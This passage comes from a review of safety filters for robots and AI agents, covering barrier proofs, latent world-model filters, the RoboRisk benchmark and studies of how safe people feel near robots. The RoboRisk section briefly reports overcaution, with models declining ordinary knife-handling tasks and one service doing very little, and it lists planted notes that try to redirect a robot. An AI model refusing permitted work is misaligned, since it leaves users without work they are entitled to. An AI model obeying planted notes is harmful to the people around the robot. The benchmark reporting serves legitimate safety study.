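
On a separate set of more than 50 hand-written constraints, GPT-4o found 78% when asked for all of them at once and 99% when asked about one pair of objects at a time. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until the answers were accurate enough on their validation data, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. In a cluttered room that needs 20 constraints, a model that misses each one independently with a probability of 1% has an 18% chance of missing at least one.

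About 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. These do no direct harm, but they keep the robot out of safe areas, and enough of them could leave the filter's optimisation problem without a solution.

The barrier theorem therefore proves only that the robot stays in the allowed region if it starts there, the map and labels are right, and the list of constraints is complete. The tests also used scenes in which nothing moved except the robot and what it held.

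### Filters that learn the state from images

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe in equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for one of them, spilling sweets from an open bag. It relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how each action will change it. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ learns to be negative on failures. The filter then approximates a function that satisfies

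V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where the maximum is over the robot's actions and z′ is the predicted next latent state. If V is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. In one simulated run, an arm knocked two blocks at step 14 and they had fallen by step 28. The classifier reported a failure only at step 28, but V was already negative at step 14. The filter hands control to a backup policy when an action would bring V close to zero.

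Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a real arm, including 150 demonstrations in which it spilled sweets. Without the filter, a deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and in three of those it spilled only one sweet. By the bound applied earlier to the Fetch trial, 4 failures in 15 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 51%.

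The filter also worked on bags of the same brand in other colours. It failed on two kinds of M&M bag, which were stiffer than the training bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network recognised the new bags as similar but had not learned how they move. They write that, even in theory, the assurance covers only failures captured in the robot's "representation of the world". Their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong.

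A later method, *AnySafe* (2025), lets a user define the failure with an image at run time, so the filter does not need retraining for each new hazard. However, someone still has to think of the hazard and find an image of it.

### What a learned state can lose

World models are unreliable outside their training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a model trained on data in which no car entered one of the two forbidden regions. When the model simulated a car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

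Their remedy is to train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. The disagreement threshold has a statistical guarantee that limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations. The guarantee does not cover how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no examples of them.

The latent state can also leave out something important that the camera shows clearly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a simulated ball in a maze containing a block whose position varied and appeared only in the images. If two scenes have the same latent state, any filter that uses it must make the same decision in both, however good its mathematics.

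They scored 598 unsafe actions for danger and set the filter to accept only actions that score below the 11th lowest of these scores. A new unsafe action from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that the filter accepts it is at most 11/599, or 1.8%. They then compared three latent states by testing whether each one recorded the block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

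| Latent state | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16% |

All three filters came close to the target rate overall, but the one that used the planner's own model accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The statistical guarantee averages over all hazards, so a filter can meet it while missing many unsafe actions of one kind, just as a limit on expected harm can be met despite a few terrible runs. The guarantee also assumes that future unsafe actions resemble the random ones in the data. A planner proposes different actions, a case Mootz and colleagues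 leave to future work.

Some theorems extend a certificate from the latent state to the real system. Mootz and colleagues describe a 2025 theorem by Paul Lutkus and colleagues that requires a safety margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. Their own earlier work adds a margin for how much safety varies among real states that share a latent state. Computing either margin requires the true state, which a robot that works from images does not have.

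### Filters for language agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to agents that read and write text. They argue that refusing to act can be dangerous, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their filter is a small language model that learns from simulated outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. When it rejects an action, it proposes a safe one.

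When this model steered a simulated car throughout, it failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a similar controller given the car's exact state. Its main weakness was overconfidence, as it flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery went on to fail.

In another test, the model advised a driver simulated by a second language model. The driver's failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, it fell from 68% to 57%, so the benefit depended heavily on how the driver reacted. In a shopping test, the filter kept the basket within budget from seven of eight starting points, the same as GPT-4o without a filter. Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and that they trained each filter for one fixed definition of safety.

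### RoboRisk

Since then, general-purpose models have begun to control robot arms directly. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, tested six of them on RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. The tasks cover five kinds of risk:

- an instruction that is itself harmful, such as putting a phone in water;
- an acceptable instruction with a dangerous obvious route, such as moving a cup to a coaster beyond a laptop;
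- a sudden change, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket;
- a written note that tries to redirect the robot;
- a fact that the robot has to remember, such as an allergy.

Human reviewers decided whether each run was harmful. They included likely harm as well as actual harm, so carrying milk over a power strip counted even if none spilled. The physical tests used silicone knives, unpowered electronics and a mannequin.

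Zhu and colleagues then added LEASH, which consists of 13 written safety rules and three checks. The checks come before the task, before each action, and before the robot opens its gripper or pours. At each check, a fast model called Jev computes a safety score from the camera images, and a low score blocks the step. The table gives the share of harmful runs in simulation (276 runs per setting) and the number of harmful runs out of 13 on the physical arm.

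| Model | Simulation | Simulation with LEASH | Physical arm | Physical arm with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 | 5 |

LEASH reduced harm in every comparison. Dangerous routes, the category that includes the cup and the laptop, were the hardest for most models. In simulated runs of that category, GPT-6 Astra caused harm 32% of the time without LEASH. With LEASH, it caused no harm but completed only 60% of the runs safely.

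These test results prove nothing about tasks outside the benchmark. None of the 13 physical runs caused harm, which is compatible with a harm rate of up to 21%. None of the 276 simulated runs did either, which lowers the bound to 1.1% if the runs are independent. But the 92 tasks belong to 19 families, and tasks within a family mostly differ only in which object they involve. If only the families count as independent, the bound is 15%.

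The rules also closely match the tests. One rule forbids carrying open containers of liquid over things that must stay dry, and others mention allergies, medicine doses and heating appliances, all of which appear in the tasks. The benchmark therefore shows how well LEASH handles hazards its designers foresaw, but provides little evidence about how it handles unforeseen ones, which is the harder problem that Sinha and colleagues describe.

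The comparison also does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the checks, because the models without LEASH received neither. The rules probably account for much of the difference. In simulation, the first check stopped only about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. More than 99.9% of the actions that the later checks approved for these two models were safe, but that is weak evidence that the checks work, since such models rarely propose anything dangerous. When GPT-6 Luna was the planner, 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the action check, depending on which model did the checking.

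A low harm rate can also come from doing very little. A commercial robot-control service called Dream caused no harm on a smaller set of tasks but safely completed only 28% of them. On the physical arm, none of the models managed to move a cleaver around the mannequin's hand or hand over a knife, with or without LEASH. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models that had declined started at once. The researchers suspect that built-in rules make these models overcautious near people.

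### Certificates beneath a fallible planner

Some of the harm in RoboRisk did not depend on meaning. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 drove the physical arm into the tabletop, and Grok 4.7 also hit the wrist camera. A barrier filter with an accurate map could have blocked these movements without any information about the task.

A low-level filter is also much faster. Each call to Jev takes 1.5 to 2 seconds. In that time, a person's hand moves at least 2.4 metres at 1.6 m/s, the speed Thumm and colleagues assume in their energy proof. The filter of Brunke and colleagues runs 45 times a second, so the hand moves less than 4 centimetres between updates. Their filter also enforces collision constraints alongside the semantic ones, so collision avoidance stays active even if the language model fails to identify a hazard.

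A proven cap on contact energy also helps against misuse. It still applies when a user orders the robot to hit someone, as long as the user cannot alter the software and the proof's other assumptions hold. The cap would not stop the robot from putting a second sleeping pill in someone's milk, which is another RoboRisk task.

Sinha and colleagues see this division of labour as natural, with a planner that reasons about meaning and a controller that enforces physical limits. They warn that mismatches between the two layers can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. For example, the energy limits for a trapped hand allow a blunt tool to move almost five times as fast as a sharp edge. If the planner labels a knife as a spoon, the controller will work as designed but apply the blunt-tool limit, so the knife may move too fast. A designer can avoid this by applying the sharp-edge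 limit whenever the label is uncertain, but the robot will then carry many spoons more slowly than necessary.

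## Studies of how people behave around robots and how safe they feel

A proof about a robot's speed or energy near people usually depends on what those people do. Thumm and colleagues, for example, assume that no part of anyone's body approaches their arm faster than 1.6 m/s. With a person nearby, the next state depends on the person's action h as well as on the policy:

x′ = f(x, π(x), h)

The designer trains the robot's policy π but does not control the person's action h. To prove a Lyapunov or barrier condition, the designer therefore chooses a set H(x) of actions the person might take in state x and checks that the condition holds for every h in that set. A larger set covers more of what people actually do but leaves the robot fewer actions that satisfy the condition.

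### Stopping distance under different assumptions

The specification ISO/TS 15066 describes a rule called speed and separation monitoring, under which a robot must always be able to stop before anyone reaches it. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, express it as

d ≥ w(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + ε

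Here d is the gap between robot and person, v is the robot's speed, w is the fastest the person might approach, T is the robot's reaction time, a is its braking rate and ε is the error in the measured position. The robot takes T + v/a to stop. The first term is the distance the person could cover in that time, and the next two add up to the distance the robot covers.

Tusseyeva and colleagues used w = 2 m/s, T = 0.1 s, a = 5 m/s² and ε = 4 mm. At 1 m/s, their robot stops in 0.3 seconds. It moves 20 cm in that time, and the person could move 60 cm. A lower w allows a smaller gap or a faster robot.

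| Assumed approach speed | Gap needed at 1 m/s | Highest robot speed at a gap of 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s (worst case) | 80 cm | 0.53 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s (a learned prediction, say) | 35 cm | 1.34 m/s |
| 0 (person stands still) | 20 cm | 1.78 m/s |

If the robot relies on the prediction of 0.5 m/s and someone 35 cm away suddenly reaches out at 2 m/s, the robot will still be moving at about 0.9 m/s when they touch. This happens even though the formula is correct, because the assumption about w was wrong.

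### Worst cases and frozen robots

With w = 2 m/s, the rule is sound as long as nobody moves faster than that, but it also forbids the robot to move when a person is within 20 cm. In a crowd, such caution can bring a robot to a standstill, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) points out that performance suffers even before the robot freezes. In one experiment, performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while in another the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

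According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path, unless it also models how people cooperate with it. In a dense crowd, a gap may open only because someone steps aside for the robot, so a forecast that ignores the robot will not include that gap.

Even a worst-case analysis assumes some limits on what the person can do. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) includes a simulated game in which a person tries to collide with a vehicle. The person moves at a constant speed and can turn only at a limited rate, so the analysis doesn't cover someone who starts running.

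### Predictions that change people's behaviour

Conformal prediction is a common way to put a safety margin around a learned forecast. Suppose engineers record how far a predictor misses the true positions of 99 people. If the next person comes from the same population, the predictor has a 95% chance of missing by no more than the 95th smallest of those errors. If the 95th smallest error is 40 cm, the robot stays at least 40 cm away from the predicted position.

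Rahaman (2026) warns in *When Environments Shift* that such guarantees fail when conditions differ from those in the data, for example when traffic is heavier, visibility is poorer or social norms are different. Rahaman models the data with a generative network and widens the margin to allow for that network's errors.

The robot's own behavior can also cause the change. Pedestrians may notice that a delivery robot always gives way and start cutting in front of it. The engineers then need a wider margin, which makes the robot more cautious and may encourage more people to cut in. If each new margin is 30 cm plus half the previous one, the margins settle at 60 cm, but if it is 30 cm plus all of the previous one, they grow without limit.

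Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, gives conditions under which repeated recalibration converges. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) estimates how much a planned policy change could alter people's behaviour, and allows for that before making the change. The plan is fixed for each episode, so the robot does not adjust it to what people do during the episode. Both methods still need an assumption about how strongly people react to the robot.

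### The game between a person and an AI system

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) describe the interaction between a person and an AI system, such as a robot, car or chatbot, as a game. They define safety as meeting the person's critical needs at all times. They treat these needs as constraints that the system must never break, and use the person's values to determine what it should maximise. Injury, financial ruin and psychological harm all count as failures.

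The complete state of the game includes the person's beliefs and intentions, which the system cannot observe. The calculation therefore uses only the system's internal state z. A margin ℓ(z) is negative when the system judges that a need may have gone unmet. The value of the game satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max min V(z′)}

where the maximum is over the system's actions and the minimum is over the person's possible actions, H(z). Nakamura and colleagues' filter for spilled sweets uses the same equation without the person. If V(z) is zero or more, the system can avoid failure whatever the person does within H(z).

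The choice of H(z) can determine whether a robot freezes. For example, suppose a robot meets someone in a corridor and can pass on the left, pass on the right or wait. If H(z) includes people who might step either way, both passes could end in a collision, so waiting is the only safe action. If H(z) includes only people who keep to one side, the robot can pass on the other.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a safety filter based on this game works with any task policy and any human behaviour in H(z). The proof assumes that the system starts in a state from which its fallback policy can maintain safety, and that its monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. The theorem covers only failures that the system can recognise. They note that a chatbot, for example, may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark.

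Bajcsy and Fisac also say that nobody yet has models of people that account for context and carry over to new situations. Such models would need "appropriate pessimism", enough to make the assurance robust without making the system too cautious to be useful. They suggest using generative AI to simulate many plausible human responses, but expect this to yield only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters would still be possible.

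### Filters tested with drivers

Pandya and colleagues built a filter of this kind for language agents, but its equations average over what could happen next instead of assuming a worst-case person. In their test of driving advice, they used a second language model as the driver and put the safe steering action in the adviser's prompt. The test therefore shows how well the adviser could persuade the driver, but gives little evidence about whether it could find the safe action itself.

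In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested learned filters on 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group of 29 had a last-resort filter, which does nothing until a learned safety value reaches zero and then takes over completely. Another 29 had a smooth filter, which uses the same learned value in a barrier condition and changes the driver's inputs as little as possible. The other 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their assigned filter, if any, then five more without help. The researchers told all three groups that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session.

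The smooth filter cut crashes and departures from the track to nearly zero, significantly fewer than without a filter. It was not significantly safer than the last-resort filter, but drivers using it reported significantly more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction. It intervened more often (30.3% of the time, against 19.7%), but its average correction was 40% smaller. Since both filters used the same network to assess danger, this is good evidence that people's feelings about a filter depend both on how well it protects them and on how it intervenes.

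Oh and colleagues did not treat other cars as adversaries, because an opponent who wants a crash can always swerve into the car alongside, and a filter that guarded against this would make overtaking impossible. The smooth filter did not significantly reduce collisions with other cars. The participants felt no physical motion, which limits what the study can show about comfort in a real car.

*Can I join you?* (2026) also tested a filter, but only with videos. Participants compared pairs of clips in which a group of robots rearranged itself after another robot disturbed it, in settings such as a lift and a hallway. One version used a simple model of social forces, and the other added both predictive control and a barrier filter, so the study cannot separate the effects of these two additions.

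### How safe people feel near a safe robot

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near a robot, regardless of the robot's measured behaviour. Sinha and colleagues relate it to legibility and predictability. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the robot's goal early, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. When an arm reaches for one of two side-by-side cups, a straight path is predictable but may at first look much the same for either cup. Swinging wide towards one side reveals the goal sooner but is less predictable.

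In the experiment by Tusseyeva and colleagues, 48 people sorted small parts at a table while a robot arm moved cubes beside them. The stopping-distance rule protected them throughout. In one condition, the arm kept to a fixed path and slowed down when the person came near. In another, it continually replanned its path, which cut the average time per cube from 20.0 to 11.8 seconds.

Participants ranked the fixed path above replanning for how safe they felt (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that 34 people ranked the fixed path higher and 14 ranked replanning higher. Heart rates and ratings of nervousness and calm did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

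In two more conditions, the arm slowed when the person's heart rate rose, and a rise of 20 beats per minute halved its speed limit. The arm got less done, and people felt no safer. On the fixed path, perceived safety fell from 4.31 to 4.08 out of 5, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that more frequent stops made people nervous. But the drop was only just significant (p = 0.041) and one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

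Evidence is mixed on whether people get used to robots. Tusseyeva and colleagues varied the order of the conditions, and the average rating rose from 3.91 after the first condition to 4.27 after the second. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 people met a robot in a hallway at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, and their comfort did not increase over five trials. Twenty of them already knew mobile robots, so they may have had less to get used to. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) also found that perceived safety stayed about the same with repeated exposure.

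Researchers can't put participants in real danger, which limits what these studies can test. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), 21 people watched a four-legged robot walk towards them and drop a screwdriver about a metre away. Obstacle avoidance and a timer that halted the robot helped keep them safe. People may react differently to a robot they believe could hurt them.

People can also be hurt without contact. *Tangles* (Benford, Garrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of road incidents involving horses in which 44.5% of injuries came from incidents where nothing hit the horse. A robot that narrowly avoids someone may likewise cause a fall.

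### Risk levels for psychological harm

Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, in *AV-PsySafe*, adapt the car industry's ratings of physical hazards to stress, fear and loss of trust in automated vehicles. They define psychological safety as the absence of unacceptable psychological risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Each hazard receives three scores:

- severity, from 1 for brief effects such as a racing heart to 3 for lasting ones such as depression;
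- exposure, from 1 for rare situations to 4 for common ones;
- controllability, from 1 for situations that are easy to control to 3 for those that are difficult.

Their table is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, which has the strictest requirements. Totals below 7 receive no level.

Sirgabsou and colleagues give the example of a car with a brake fault that swerves during a lane change, rejects the driver's request to take over and displays a message too vague to understand in time. They score this as 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, or level A. The 1 is for controllability, because they think the driver or the car could choose among several manoeuvres. But the car had just refused to give the driver control. A controllability score of 3 would raise the total to 9 and the level to C, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's judgement.

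The framework covers only people in an "average range of psychological state", which excludes, for example, passengers with severe anxiety or trauma from an earlier ride. In *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) propose estimating severity by measuring trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support, with questionnaires or with signals such as eye gaze and heart rate. Heart rate may be unreliable, because in the robot arm experiment it did not differ significantly between conditions that people ranked differently. Both framework papers demonstrate their methods on hypothetical scenarios and do not test them on drivers.

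### Why one function V falls short

In *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured people's stress as a robot arm approached the head, chest or abdomen, and fitted it as a function of the arm's speed and minimum distance. A barrier filter could keep this function below a limit, as it could with contact energy, but the proof would apply to the fitted function and not to what any particular person feels.

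One reason is that feelings depend on history. Someone startled by a robot yesterday may be more afraid today at the same speed and distance, and Sirgabsou and colleagues note that minor bad experiences can add up to effects that appear much later. A designer could add a memory variable to the state, as Chow and colleagues did to record whether an accident had happened. But the proof would then need a rule for how fear grows and fades, and the findings above conflict on whether it fades.

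People also differ in how they respond to the same robot behavior. A function fitted to the average participant in the robot-arm study would rate the fixed path as safer than replanning, but 14 of the 48 participants felt safer with replanning. In the hallway study, comfort ratings varied more at the higher speed, with a standard deviation of 29% to 36%, compared with 17% to 28% at the lower speed.

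People's behaviour can change as well as their feelings. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and not develop their own skills. A proof based on how someone drove in the first week may not hold in the tenth, just as retraining a policy can invalidate an old certificate.

A Lyapunov proof can show that a robot respects a safety limit, but it cannot determine whose limit to use. Benford and colleagues note that people sometimes want collisions, as in children's play and adult sport. They favour keeping people "as safe as necessary" rather than "as safe as possible", a distinction they take from research on risky play. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for a person's needs: rules set by society and designers, common sense, direct feedback, and inference from the person's behaviour. These sources can conflict, for instance when a child wants a rougher game than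 the manufacturer allows.

### An average that hides a group

Suppose 100 people share a building with a robot, and the robot's safety limit is an average of one frightening encounter per person per week. Ninety people can easily step aside and have 0.2 such encounters each per week. The other ten use wheelchairs and have eight each. The weekly total is 18 + 80 = 98, an average of 0.98 per person, so the robot stays within its limit even though ten people have 82% of the encounters.

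A proof that expected harm stays within the budget would be valid here, even though the average harm to wheelchair users is eight times the limit. Limiting the harm in the worst tenth of weeks would not help either if every week is like this one. A separate budget for each group would expose the problem. With the method of Chow and colleagues, each group would need its own Lyapunov function and one-step condition.

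The designer must then know which groups to separate, and there may be no policy that satisfies every budget and still completes the task. Visible differences between people may not be the right basis for these groups. *Integrating Perceptions* reports that people fell into distinct groups by how safe they felt.

### Personal limits, learned preferences and separate tests

The simplest remedy is to let people set their own limits, as long as these are stricter than the physical one. If someone wants an extra 50 cm, the designer can add it to the stopping-distance formula. At 1 m/s, the robot then needs a gap of 1.3 metres instead of 0.8, and under the same assumptions it will always stop at least 50 cm short of that person. The proof still holds, but the robot must recognise who is nearby, and it will be slower around everyone if it applies the strictest limit in the room.

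A robot could also learn people's preferences from their behaviour, so they don't have to state their needs. *Integrating Perceptions* fits a parameter to people's perceptions, and its value is lower for people who feel safer. An estimate like this could be wrong for someone with unusual reactions, so it is safer to use it only to tighten a limit. Pandya and colleagues leave it to future work to develop filters that adapt to different people's needs.

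The remaining option is to leave comfort out of the certificate. A designer would prove the physical limits, then test several controllers that satisfy them and choose the one people prefer. Tusseyeva and colleagues found different safety rankings under the same stopping rule, and Oh and colleagues found that people felt different levels of control with the same learned estimate of danger. Both results support this approach, because a designer could improve how people felt without weakening the physical protection.

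This approach gives no guarantee about comfort, and designers under pressure may neglect it because they don't have to prove it. They also can't fully separate comfort from physical safety, because a frightened worker may jump backwards or grab the robot's arm. If H(x) does not include that action, the proof of physical safety no longer applies.
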